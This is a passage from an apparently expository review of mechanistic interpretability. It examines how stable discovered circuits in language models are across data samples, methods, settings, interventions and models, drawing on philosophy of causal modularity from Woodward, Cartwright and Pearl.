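To see how much the estimates matter, Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG repeatedly on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of that Llama model. They used the indirect object task, subject–verb agreement (choosing a singular or plural verb) and Greater-Than (completing a year so that it is later than one in the prompt). They varied the data in three ways:

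- **Bootstrap:** draw 100 new datasets from the original one with replacement, so that some prompts appear several times and others not at all
- **Fresh datasets:** generate new prompts for the same task
- **Paraphrase:** reword the prompts (for every task except subject–verb agreement)

They then compared the resulting circuits with one another and measured circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

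| | Bootstrap | Fresh datasets | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Jaccard index | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |
| Mean circuit error | 0.440 | 0.300 | 0.150 |

Two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard index of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. The paraphrase column looks better partly because it leaves out subject–verb agreement, on which the Llama circuits have an error of about 0.75 whatever the data. But the gap in overlap remains among the five combinations of model and task that appear in all three columns, where the mean Jaccard index is 0.43 for bootstrap, 0.75 for fresh datasets and 0.80 for paraphrase.

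This order is odd because bootstrapping is meant to imitate drawing a fresh dataset, so the first two figures should be similar, and rewording should, if anything, add variation. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the mechanism is more robust to rewording than the individual edges are to sampling. But the bootstrap circuits also had much higher error. On the indirect object task in Llama-3.2-1B, their mean error was 0.66, compared with 0.15 for fresh datasets, so something else probably differed between the tests, such as the number of prompts or the size of the circuits.

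The bootstrap results also vary by model:

| Mean Jaccard index, bootstrap | Indirect object | Subject–verb agreement | Greater-Than |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 1.00 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.33 |

Méloux and colleagues conclude that circuits are less stable in larger models. Their results fit this, but the Llama models also differ from GPT-2 in design and training data, and a billion parameters is still very small by current standards. Circuit size may also matter. In a separate comparison of settings, the instruction-tuned model's indirect object circuits had only 3 to 12 edges. Circuits this small can look unstable after very small changes. For example, two seven-edge circuits that share six edges have a Jaccard index of 6/8, or 0.75.

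They tentatively propose calling a circuit stable if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Of the eight results in the table, only GPT-2's circuit for subject–verb agreement meets this standard.

### From uneven scores to unstable edges

The instability starts with the edge scores, which vary from prompt to prompt. Méloux and colleagues computed these scores exactly for GPT-2 small on two tasks by patching every edge separately. The standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was typically about half its mean. Because exact patching has no approximation error, this spread comes from real differences in how much the edge matters on each prompt. With the faster EAP method, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

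Averaging over many prompts reduces this variation, but because of the cut-off, the small variation that remains can still decide whether an edge is included. Suppose the cut-off is 0.020 and each sample has 100 prompts. If an edge's true importance and standard deviation are both 0.021, its sample average has a standard error of 0.0021 and will clear the cut-off in about 68% of samples. If both are 0.030, it will clear the cut-off almost every time.

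If 60 edges always clear the cut-off and 80 borderline ones each clear it half the time, an average circuit has 100 edges. Two such circuits share about 80 edges (all 60 reliable ones and a quarter of the others) and have about 120 distinct edges between them, so their Jaccard index is 0.67. GPT-2 small had the same score on the indirect object task. That score could therefore come from circuits that share a stable set of edges and differ only in the borderline ones, or from several quite different circuits that each perform the task. In GPT-2 the overlaps sometimes cluster around more than one value, which Méloux and colleagues say could be a sign of either.

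Using more prompts makes it easier to predict whether a borderline edge will be included. With 10,000 prompts instead of 100, the edge at 0.021 would clear the cut-off almost every time. But a precise average can still misdescribe every prompt. If an edge scores 0.04 on half the prompts and zero on the rest, a large enough sample will reliably give an average close to 0.02. The circuit will be stable, even though this edge doesn't matter for the task on half the prompts.

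### Scoring edges more exactly

Some of the variation comes from approximation, which a better method can reduce. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose a method called CEAP, which corrects a flaw in how EAP-IG combines its slopes. Both methods move the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in K small steps. At each step they record the edge's activation a and the slope g of the output measure with respect to it. For each number in the activation, the two scores are:

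EAP-IG: (a_K − a_0) × (g_0 + g_1 + … + g_{K−1}) / K

CEAP: g_0(a_1 − a_0) + g_1(a_2 − a_1) + … + g_{K−1}(a_K − a_{K−1})

EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average slope, as if the activation moved at a constant rate. CEAP multiplies each slope by the change that took place at that slope. (The C stands for conductance, the name for the quantity that this sum approximates.)

In an example with two steps, the activation on edge A goes from 0 to 0.9 while the slope is 1, then from 0.9 to 1 while the slope is 5. Its contribution to the output is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5, or 1.4, which is its CEAP score. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 1 by the average slope of 3, which gives a score of 3. The activation on edge B goes from 0 to 1 at a constant rate with a slope of 2 throughout, so both methods give it 2. EAP-IG ranks A first, but patching B would change the output more.

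Wu and colleagues prove that conductance ranks edges in the same order as patching whenever the output is a sum of separate branches, and that the EAP-IG score doesn't always do so. A transformer is not such a sum, because one head's output can determine where a later head attends. Wu and colleagues reply that any way of combining branches is a sum to a first approximation. This is a reason to expect CEAP to do better, but it doesn't guarantee a correct ranking in a real model.

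They tested CEAP on two GPT-2 and two Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using the same three tasks as Méloux and colleagues. For each sentence template, they drew four samples of 1,000 from about 10,000 prompts, found a circuit from each sample, and compared the six possible pairs of circuits. CEAP circuits overlapped with each other about as much as EAP-IG circuits did, or more, and were about as faithful. With only four samples per comparison, some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

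Keeping the templates separate matters because Wu and colleagues also found circuits for single prompts, and these depended heavily on the template. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges. This doesn't necessarily contradict the overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found under paraphrase, because they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets. If a dataset and its reworded version both contain a mixture of sentence patterns, their averages can agree even though each pattern has its own circuit. Méloux and colleagues also didn't paraphrase the subject–verb prompts, where Wu and colleagues found the split.

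### Voting on each component

Another approach is to keep the discovery method and leave out any component that it doesn't select consistently. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, do this as follows:

1. Make 1,000 reduced copies of the dataset, deleting each example with probability p (0.6 by default for images).
2. Run the discovery method on each copy.
3. Count the share of runs in which each component appears.
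4. Include a component if this share is above a threshold τ (0.95 by default for images), exclude it if it is absent from more than that share of runs, and otherwise abstain. Components with an abstention stay out of the circuit.

This costs only about 2.4 times as much as one ordinary run, because the copies can reuse the same model computations. It also comes with a guarantee against edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. The argument is short. If someone changes r examples, a run is unaffected whenever it would have deleted all r of them anyway, which has probability p^r. The change can therefore lower a component's share of the votes by at most 1 − p^r. A share that starts above τ stays above one half as long as p^r is at least 1.5 − τ, so the guarantee covers

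r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

edits, where the brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95 this is 1.17, which rounds down to 1. The default guarantee for image circuits therefore covers a change to one photograph. Anani and colleagues report guarantees for up to 59 edits, but with τ at 0.95 that would mean deleting about 99% of the examples in every run, which is practical only with a large dataset.

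The guarantee also seems slightly weaker than stated. They say that the decision about a certified component stays the same after the edits, but the argument above protects only a majority of the votes. For example, a discovery method might select an edge unless one particular new prompt is in the data. The edge gets every vote on the original dataset, but after someone swaps that prompt in, it gets only the 60% of votes from runs that delete the prompt. That is a majority but below 95%, so the procedure would abstain.

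In GPT-2 small, certified circuits were smaller than ordinary EAP-IG circuits with the same perfect accuracy on the task:

| Share of the model's edges | EAP-IG | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 30.0% | 12.9% |
| Indirect object, harder version | 20.0% | 12.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.0% | 1.0% |

Anani and colleagues found a circuit in image classifiers for each of 100 kinds of object. When they repeated the discovery on other collections of photographs of the same objects, the certified circuits generally overlapped more than the ordinary ones. In the network ResNet-101, certified circuits also used fewer components (34%, compared with 70% for ordinary circuits) and recognized more of the photographs (95%, compared with 83%). The components that the certification procedure left out often responded to things that accompany the object, and for digital watches they responded mainly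 to hands and wrists.

The accuracy figures are poor evidence that the circuits describe the network. On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, the full network recognizes 7% and the certified circuits 94%. A circuit that succeeds where the network fails is not reproducing what the network does, although Anani and colleagues present this result as better generalization. The test is also lenient because each circuit is tested only on photographs of its own object, so a crocodile circuit that output "crocodile" for every photograph would score 100%.

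The certificate covers only changes to the data. It does not show that the circuit is accurate, or that it would be found again if other choices changed. A method that makes the same mistake on every copy of the dataset will still have its result certified. The guarantee complements the one from Hadad and colleagues, who fixed a circuit and varied the input. A circuit could pass either test and fail the other.

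### Changing the settings

Researchers also have to choose how to ablate, how to combine scores and which method to use. Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of these choices on the same Greater-Than data in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They compared each resulting circuit with the median circuit of the seven, which came from EAP-IG with mean ablation.

| Settings | Edges | Circuit error | Jaccard index with the median circuit |
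|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, mean ablation | 28 | 0.19 | 1.000 |
| EAP-IG, patching from corrupted prompts | 16 | 0.20 | 0.571 |
| EAP-IG with only two points | 16 | 0.20 | 0.419 |
| EAP, patching | 23 | 0.20 | 0.417 |
| EAP-IG, a separate mean for each position | 33 | 0.41 | 0.298 |
| EAP-IG on activations, patching | 17 | 0.20 | 0.098 |
| EAP-IG, patching, median score instead of sum | 10 | 0.20 | 0.086 |

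The last circuit shares only three edges with the first. Using a separate mean for each token position, instead of one mean for all positions, roughly doubles the circuit error. In 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reported that faithfulness scores depend on such choices, and the newer figures show that the edges a researcher finds also depend on them.

Méloux and colleagues also corrupted prompts for GPT-2 small by adding random noise to the token vectors, at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5. The circuit changed with the strength of the noise, and the overlap between circuits varied most at around 0.2. Some of this is expected, because the components that pass on a small disturbance may differ from those that pass on a large one.

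These results depend on how the variable is set, as in the case of the plant that gets all its water on the last day. A circuit found under every kind of replacement would support a deeper explanation than one found under only one kind.

The formula for the score matters too, even when the circuit and the ablation are fixed. Faithfulness is a ratio, so it can become extreme when the full model hardly responds to the difference between the clean and corrupted prompts. Suppose a circuit gives these results on two prompts:

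| | Change in the model's output | Change in the circuit's output | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 5.00 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The circuit looks far worse on the first prompt, even though it is off by only 0.08 there, compared with 0.20 on the second. The average of the two ratios is 2.88, but the ratio of the total changes is 0.85. Wu and colleagues find that very bad scores on single prompts mostly arise this way, and regard them as largely harmless. Such cases would be easier to judge if researchers reported the differences along with the ratios.

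### The control can vary too

To show that a group of components matters, researchers often compare removing it with removing a random group of the same size. The random group is also a sample, and many papers use only one. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) includes a good example of how relying on a single random group can go wrong.

Xu studied induction heads, which let a model continue a pattern it has already seen. Each of the 2,000 test sequences was filler containing a random pair of tokens, A then B, and ended with A again. The model was right if it predicted B. Pythia 1B, which has about a billion parameters, did so 4.05% of the time. Its accuracy fell to zero after Xu removed the eleven heads that best fitted the induction pattern.

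The control removed the same number of heads from the same layers, chosen at random. With the first random seed, accuracy rose to 36.05%, nine times that of the intact model. This result alone might suggest that the layers contain heads that suppress the ability. Xu repeated the control with eight other seeds in this model and in two others, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which has a billion active parameters.

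| | Intact model | First seed | Mean of eight other seeds | Range of those eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65–28.30% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75–1.95% |
| OLMoE | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85–15.60% |

For OLMo, all nine seeds led to the same conclusion. For Pythia, the first seed gave the highest value, and Xu could not reproduce the jump by removing smaller groups of suspect heads. The main claim still holds because accuracy was lower without the induction heads than under every control, but no single figure reliably describes how much more those heads matter than others. With the least favorable seed, removing random heads was enough to cause most of the loss in accuracy, lowering it from 4.05% to 0.65%.

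### Do unstable edges matter if the function is stable?

Six of the seven settings for Greater-Than gave a circuit error of 0.19 or 0.20, although some of the circuits shared few edges. Someone who only wants to change a model's behaviour might reasonably ignore these differences in edges.

Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) use circuits for that purpose in *CircuitSteer*. They start with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. They draw an edge between two features at successive sampled layers if both are active on the same prompts and point in similar directions in the residual stream. To find a circuit for toxic language, for example, they keep the 30 edges most specific to toxic prompts. They then average the directions of the circuit's features at each layer and subtract a multiple of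 this average from the residual stream while the model generates text.

They report that drawing new examples with different seeds left these vectors and their effect on behaviour unchanged. Averaging could produce this result even if some edges changed each time. If a new sample replaced one feature in eight with another that pointed in nearly the same direction, the average would hardly change.

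Their test of circuit size shows more directly that the effect depends only loosely on which edges are kept. In Gemma-2-2B, keeping 30 edges lowered the toxicity score by 0.229, and keeping 179 lowered it by 0.244. These reductions are almost equal, even though the smaller set is part of the larger one and their Jaccard index is therefore only 30/179, or 0.17.

But a stable effect is weak evidence that the edges are right. In another test on the same model, Saadatinia and colleagues replaced the trained autoencoder with a random one. The method still lowered toxicity by 0.062, compared with 0.075 for the full version, a difference too small to mean much with 50 toxic prompts. The choice of features mattered more for sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe), where only the full version worked without making the text incoherent.

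For an explanation, the edges matter more. Two circuits that each disagree with the model on 20% of inputs can disagree with each other on as many as 40%, so equal error rates don't establish that they do the same thing. Even if their outputs always matched, they would lead to different predictions about the effect of removing a particular edge. Perhaps the model sends the same information along several edges, and each method picks a different one. Treating those edges as a single variable could then give a more stable explanation than any list of edges, but someone would have to show that they carry the same information.

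Another option is to make claims only about the parts of a circuit that recur. Méloux and colleagues found 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small while varying the data and settings together. Of the model's 32,491 edges, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, and 94 appeared in at least 30% of them. Their list of the most common edges shows only four that appeared in more than 80%. Two of these connect one MLP to another, one connects an MLP to the output, and one connects head 9.9 to the output. Head 9.9 is also a Name Mover in the indirect object circuit, and Li and Subramani found the same MLPs in the circuits for many tasks. The most stable edges may therefore be ones that GPT-2 uses for almost everything, and if so, they explain little about how it compares years.

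## Do a component's causal roles survive changes elsewhere in the network?

A circuit account gives each component a role, such as copying a name or turning another head's attention away. Researchers identify these roles with the rest of the network running normally or held at average values. Users of the account may then change something else, by removing a head, editing some weights or training the model further. Whether the roles survive depends on modularity, the ability to change one causal relation without changing the others.

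### Changing one mechanism at a time

Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, requires the parts of a mechanism to be independently changeable. His simplest example is a block sliding down a slope, with gravity pulling it down and friction holding it back. Greasing the slope changes how friction depends on the force between the block and the surface, but doesn't change the pull of gravity. Someone who knows the new rule for friction can therefore combine it with the old rule for gravity to predict how the block will move.

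He also gives an example from genetics. The bacterium *E. coli* makes certain enzymes only when there is lactose to digest. In the accepted model, a regulatory gene makes a repressor that blocks the enzyme genes, and a product of lactose disables the repressor. Biologists replaced the regulatory gene with a mutant that makes no repressor. If the enzyme genes still worked as before, the cells would make the enzymes with or without lactose, and they did.

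Woodward's chapter *Invariance, Modularity, and All That* explains why interventions need this property. In an example from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, salt solution flows from one chamber into two others, which both feed a fourth. If X1 to X4 are the salt concentrations,

X2 = aX1

X3 = bX1

X4 = cX2 + dX3

Suppose X1 is 10, a is 0.5, b is 0.4, c is 0.6 and d is 0.5. Then X2 is 5, X3 is 4 and X4 is 5. If an experimenter raises X2 by one through a new pipe, X4 should rise to 5.6. But if installing the new pipe breaks the old pipe to the third chamber, X3 falls to zero and X4 falls to 3.6. The experimenter might conclude that adding salt to the second chamber lowers the concentration in the fourth.

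Hausman and Woodward argue for modularity from the meaning of causal equations. On their theory, the last equation means that X4 would change in a certain way if someone intervened on X2. Such an intervention overrides the first equation, because X2 no longer depends on X1. The last equation gives the right prediction only if the other equations still hold. If nobody could disrupt one equation without disrupting the others, it would be unclear what any of them implied about interventions. Hausman and Woodward therefore regard modularity as part of what it means for a set of equations to be causal.

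Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, tried to derive more from this idea. The causal Markov condition says roughly that once we know a variable's direct causes, learning the variable's value gives us no further information about anything it doesn't affect. Many methods for inferring causes from statistics assume this condition. Hausman and Woodward argued that anyone who rejects it must also reject the view that causes can be used to manipulate their effects.

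In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, Hausman and Woodward (2004) admitted gaps in this derivation and rebuilt the central argument. *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition* (2006) replies that the argument is invalid as stated and establishes something substantially weaker than the condition, although a reformulated modularity principle would repair it. The dispute matters less for neural networks than for economics or medicine, because researchers can set a network's activations directly and don't have to infer causes from correlations.

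### Toasters and carburettors

Cartwright (2001) argues in *Modularity* that many causal systems aren't modular. The version of modularity she attacks requires each effect to have its own cause, which can move it through its whole range without affecting anything else. Her example is a toaster in which the movement of a lever pushes up the rack and also breaks the electrical circuit. A bolt fixes the rack to the lever, so the rack has to move exactly as the lever does. The lever causes the rack to move, even though no separate cause can move the rack alone.

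Hausman replies that two effects of one cause still differ in their other causes, such as the conditions that help or hinder each one. For the rack, the bolt would be one of these. Cartwright answers that the bolt is part of the design that makes these causal laws hold, and that disturbances usually break the connection between cause and effect instead of adjusting the effect by a chosen amount. She adds that if causation required modularity, either nobody could build a bomb that was impossible to defuse, or the steps inside such a bomb wouldn't be causes and effects.

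She also denies that experimenters need modularity. Giving patients a drug may help them partly by making them feel cared for. Doctors can still isolate the drug's own effect by giving other patients a placebo and comparing the groups, even if they can't give the drug without raising hopes. If recovery rises by 12 percentage points with the drug and 5 with the placebo, and the effects of the drug itself and of feeling cared for add up, the drug itself accounts for 7. In *From metaphysics to method*, Cartwright (2006) makes a related point against the 1999 argument, which she also considers invalid. She says its premise concerns what passes a particular test for causation, not whether causes can be used to manipulate effects.

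If changing the rule for one part always changes the rule for another, Woodward takes this as a sign that we have divided the mechanism into the wrong parts. The lever and rack might then count as one part. This idea is useful for deciding whether two attention heads should have separate entries in a circuit, although a sceptic could object that modularity can never fail if we are free to redraw the parts.

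A later example of Cartwright's is a carburettor in which the shape of one chamber determines several causal relations at once. She argues that nobody can alter one of these relations without redesigning the chamber and so altering the others. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2007) replies in *Hunting Causes with Cartwright* that an intervention can overrule an equation without changing its parameters. For example, two falling objects both accelerate at g. Nobody can change g for only one of them, but someone can catch one, which sets its acceleration to zero while the other keeps falling. Similarly, a flow regulator could fix the amount of gas leaving one tube of the carburettor without changing the shape of the chamber.

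Pearl's distinction fits transformers well because an attention head uses the same weights at every token position. Patching the head's output at the last word is like catching one of the falling objects, because it overrides the result there while the head still computes its usual function everywhere else. Editing the head's weights is more like reshaping the chamber, since it can change what the head does at every position and on every task.

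### The equations hold, but the role changes

A network's own equations are modular under patching. If a researcher sets one head's output to zero, later components may receive different inputs, but each still computes the same function of its inputs. This does not guarantee that each component keeps the role a researcher has assigned to it, though the two claims are easily confused.

Take a main unit with output h, a backup unit b and a final output y:

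b = max(0, 4 − h)

y = h + b

When h is 5, b is 0 and y is 5. A researcher who ablates b finds no change in y and might reasonably write "b is idle here". This table gives y as h falls, first with b free to respond and then with b frozen at its original value of 0:

| h | y with b free | y with b frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 |

Ablating h lowers y by only 1, because b rises from 0 to 4. With b frozen at 0, the same ablation lowers y by 5. Both equations hold in every row, and only the statement "b is idle" fails, once h falls below 4. Ablating h alone lowers y by 1 and ablating b alone leaves it unchanged, but ablating both lowers it by 5, so the effects are not additive.

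The drop of 1 is h's total effect, which measures how removing h changes the network's output. The drop of 5 is its direct effect, which measures what h itself contributes to the output on an ordinary run. Neither figure is the true importance of h, because the total effect alone understates h's usual contribution and the direct effect alone greatly overstates the damage from removing it.

In Hitchcock and Woodward's terms, "b is idle" treats the value of h as a background condition. The equation b = max(0, 4 − h) makes h a variable, so it explains why b is idle when h is 5 and active when h is 3. Testing on unmodified prompts would not reveal this dependence if h never fell below 4 on those prompts.

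A total effect of zero can also have more than one cause. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) describes two simple cases. In both, a component x normally equals the input u, and the output y is the sum of x and a later component's response. In erasure, the later component always outputs −x, so y is always 0. In self-repair, the later component outputs 0 while x equals u, and outputs u once x is changed. If u is 5 and a researcher ablates x, y stays at 0 in the first network and at 5 in the second. The ablation score is zero in both, although x never affects the output in the first network and normally supplies all of it in the second.

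### Backup heads and self-repair

Language models can also compensate for removed components. When Wang and colleagues removed all three Name Movers from GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only about 5%, because the Backup Name Movers took over their role. McGrath and colleagues later found that whole attention layers can compensate for one another on prompts that ask for facts. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) asked whether models also compensate for the loss of single heads on ordinary text.

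They first measured each head's direct effect, which is how much its output raises the logit of the correct next token without passing through later components. They then replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, let everything later respond, and measured how far the logit fell. Self-repair is the difference:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

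For example, if a head contributes 0.5 to the correct logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later components make up the other 0.3. In the toy network, self-repair is −1 − (−5), or 4.

Rushing and Nanda removed each head in Pythia-1B in turn, testing the model on a million tokens of its training text, and repeated the experiment on other models. Many heads, especially in later layers, showed self-repair on average. The repair was usually incomplete, so removing a head still did some harm.

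When a head was removed, the share of its effect that later components repaired varied a great deal from token to token. On some tokens the later components overcompensated, and the model did better without the head. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the direct effect gave almost no indication of what removing the head would do. Rushing and Nanda say that a rule such as "late heads are 70% repaired" is plainly false. Researchers therefore can't correct an ablation score by multiplying it by a fixed number, as they could if the share were constant.

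Part of the repair doesn't come from heads or MLPs at all. Before a transformer computes its logits, a step called LayerNorm divides the residual stream by S, a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains becomes larger. If nothing else responds, the logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

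Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21 because the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda chose one head of Pythia-160M because it shows the effect well. For that head, S was larger than S′ on 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most. The figure was 100% with zero ablation, so this result also depends on the choice of ablation. They estimate that LayerNorm may account for about 30% of self-repair. LayerNorm can even compensate for ablating a head in the last layer of a Pythia model, where no other head or MLP receives that head's output.

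They trace another part to neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier heads write. When a head's output is removed, these neurons have less to cancel, and the logit recovers. A few neurons produce most of this effect on any one prompt, but they differ between prompts. Earlier work similarly attributed some of the backup behaviour in the indirect object task to heads that lower the score of a token the model is already about to predict. Once the Name Movers stop promoting "Mary", those heads no longer lower its score.

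None of these causes requires a component whose job is to stand by in case another one fails, though the word "backup" suggests one. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches parts of a network off at random during training and so might be expected to teach models to keep backups. Rushing and Nanda speculate that each layer moves the prediction a little closer to the right answer from wherever it currently is. Later layers would then fill in whatever was missing, whether an experimenter had removed it or an earlier layer had failed to supply it.

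### Layers that correct each other on ordinary runs

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that components respond to one another in a similar way even without an ablation. They recorded what each layer adds to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens and compared the directions of these additions. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer's addition tended to point partly opposite to the previous layer's, especially in the first two-thirds of the model.

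They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The average for neighbouring layers was about −0.2, so if two layers write vectors of equal length, the later one cancels about a fifth of what the earlier one wrote. Layers further apart showed no such opposition on average.

Two layers could oppose each other because both respond to the same earlier information, so Patrawala and colleagues also intervened. They scaled one layer's output between zero and twice its normal size and observed the next layer. The next layer's opposition grew almost linearly with the size of that output. When they removed the output, the next layer often wrote in the direction of the missing output, as in self-repair. They warn that such states never occur in normal use, and that this last effect may have a different cause.

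The next layer cancels changes in some directions of the earlier layer's output and amplifies changes in others. In Llama 3.1 8B, its calculated response to a small push in many of the main directions was about −1 per unit, which cancelled the push. In others, the response was about +0.5 per unit, making the push one and a half times as large. In pairs of layers without the correction, most responses were close to zero.

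How often the correction occurs depends on the text. In the same model, which has 31 pairs of neighbouring layers, a newline token sets off about 12 corrections on average, and "sustainability" fewer than 8. The number also rises by roughly one for every thousand tokens of earlier text. A role that a researcher identifies on short prompts may therefore fit long ones less well, even for the same task.

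Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer adds several candidate features and the next layer removes those that don't fit. For the token "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer might remove two of them. They didn't test this explanation, but even without it, their measurements mean that "this layer adds the feature *thousand*" can be true of the layer's output and false of the residual stream one layer later.

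GPT-2 is one of the two families in which they found no such correction, but researchers first observed backup heads in GPT-2 small, so the two effects can't be entirely the same. They also cause different problems for assigning roles. The backup unit in the toy network does nothing until h falls below 4, so it doesn't show up on ordinary runs. A correction nearly proportional to the earlier output does show up on them, so a researcher can include it in the account. The description "one unit in this direction disappears at the next layer" would hold under more interventions than "this layer adds one unit".

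### One component, several tasks

According to Cartwright, engineers design carburettors that aren't modular because a separate mechanism for each causal connection would waste space and materials. Instead, they make one part do several jobs. Training may well favour networks whose parts also do several jobs, and the circuits that Li and Subramani found for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLPs.

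A head can do the same thing for two tasks, so reuse alone doesn't show that a component's role is unstable. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) compared the indirect object task with one in which a model reads a list of coloured objects and gives the colour of one of them. In a larger GPT-2 model, the circuits for the two tasks shared about 78% of their attention heads.

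The model answered 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. Merullo and colleagues then adjusted four heads in the middle layers to behave as they do in the indirect object task, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. As in the experiment with the mutant gene, they changed one part, and the later heads responded as predicted by an account based on a different task. This is some of the better evidence that roles can survive a change elsewhere, though it comes from two tasks in one small model.

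### Editing one mechanism and leaving the rest alone

Shared components make a network harder to edit. Suppose an engineer wants the toy network to output 3 on an input where h would normally be 5, and edits the main unit to give 3. The output is 4, because b becomes active. Deleting b, which had seemed idle, would give the intended 3. But it would also lower y from 4 to 1 on another input, where h is 1 and b is 3.

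In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) edited many facts in language models one after another, using two well-known methods that alter MLP weights. The models gradually lost earlier edits and some of their ability at other tasks, then deteriorated abruptly. A single edit can therefore look harmless but still disturb relations that later edits depend on.

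Adding a vector to the residual stream does not change the weights, but later layers can still respond to it. Earlier researchers sometimes had to amplify a feature to ten times its highest normal value before the model's behaviour changed. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that smaller changes may fail because the next layer cancels them. In their own experiments, the correction started to weaken once they more than doubled a layer's output. If they are right, a steering experiment that fails at normal strength is poor evidence that the feature has no effect on behaviour.

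### Making the parts separable

Another approach is to train networks whose parts have fewer connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero, so each neuron connected to only a few others. They then removed everything that a given task didn't need. The remaining circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predict text equally well.

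Among models of the same total size, those with more weights set to zero predict text less well, as Cartwright's remark about waste would suggest. Larger models achieve a better combination of capability and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than the models people use have. A small circuit also isn't necessarily independent of the others. To show that it is, a researcher would have to change one circuit and check that the rest still worked.

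Parameter decomposition looks for separable parts in a trained network's weights without changing the network, so it requires computation but doesn't reduce performance. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces and learn which pieces matter on each input. They require the output to stay nearly the same when they shrink the other pieces by random amounts. Their definition of a part therefore requires that parts can, in a sense, be changed independently. Their method needs less computation and is less sensitive to its settings than an earlier one, but they tested it only on small models.

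The requirement covers only changes to components that don't matter on a given input. In the toy network with h at 5, such a method would correctly mark b as unimportant, because shrinking b leaves y at 5. But it wouldn't show that b becomes responsible for the whole output once h is removed.

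## Do the same mechanisms appear across random seeds, training checkpoints and model sizes?

Most circuit accounts describe one trained network. Retraining it from a different random seed (the number that fixes the starting weights), training it for longer or building a larger version would produce a network with different weights, and the original account might not fit it. Researchers often value a mechanism more if it appears in many networks, but on Hitchcock and Woodward's theory this does not by itself make an explanation deeper.

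### Recurrence and depth

Hitchcock and Woodward imagine two neural circuits. N1 occurs in many species, from snails to humans, and the same generalizations describe it in all of them. N2 occurs in only one species of snail. The generalizations about N1 have much wider scope, but they may hold under the same interventions on the neurons as those about N2. If so, they explain a particular animal's behaviour no more deeply than those about N2 do. Kitcher's unification theory seems to favour N1 just because more animals have it, which Hitchcock and Woodward consider a mistake.

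They give a more extreme example from cosmology. The radiation left over from the big bang has a temperature of about 3 kelvin in every region of the universe. This generalization has enormous scope, but there may be no testing interventions for it, so they deny that it explains anything.

Scope can also grow without any gain in understanding. If someone joins Galileo's law of free fall to a law about gases and calls the result one law, it covers more systems than either law alone but explains no better why an object took three seconds to fall. Listing circuit accounts for twenty networks widens scope in much the same way.

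In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, that separately trained networks develop the same features and circuits on similar tasks. If it were true, researchers could catalogue features as chemists catalogue elements. If it were mostly false, they would have to study a handful of important models and hope these stopped changing every year. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, quotes this argument and distinguishes idiographic research, which describes single cases, from nomothetic research, which looks for general findings. He thinks interpretability is mostly nomothetic.

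He considers the objection that automated methods may soon find the circuits of any new model quickly, so nobody will need to generalize from old ones. He replies that researchers would still need a theory of how models resemble each other to make sense of all those results.

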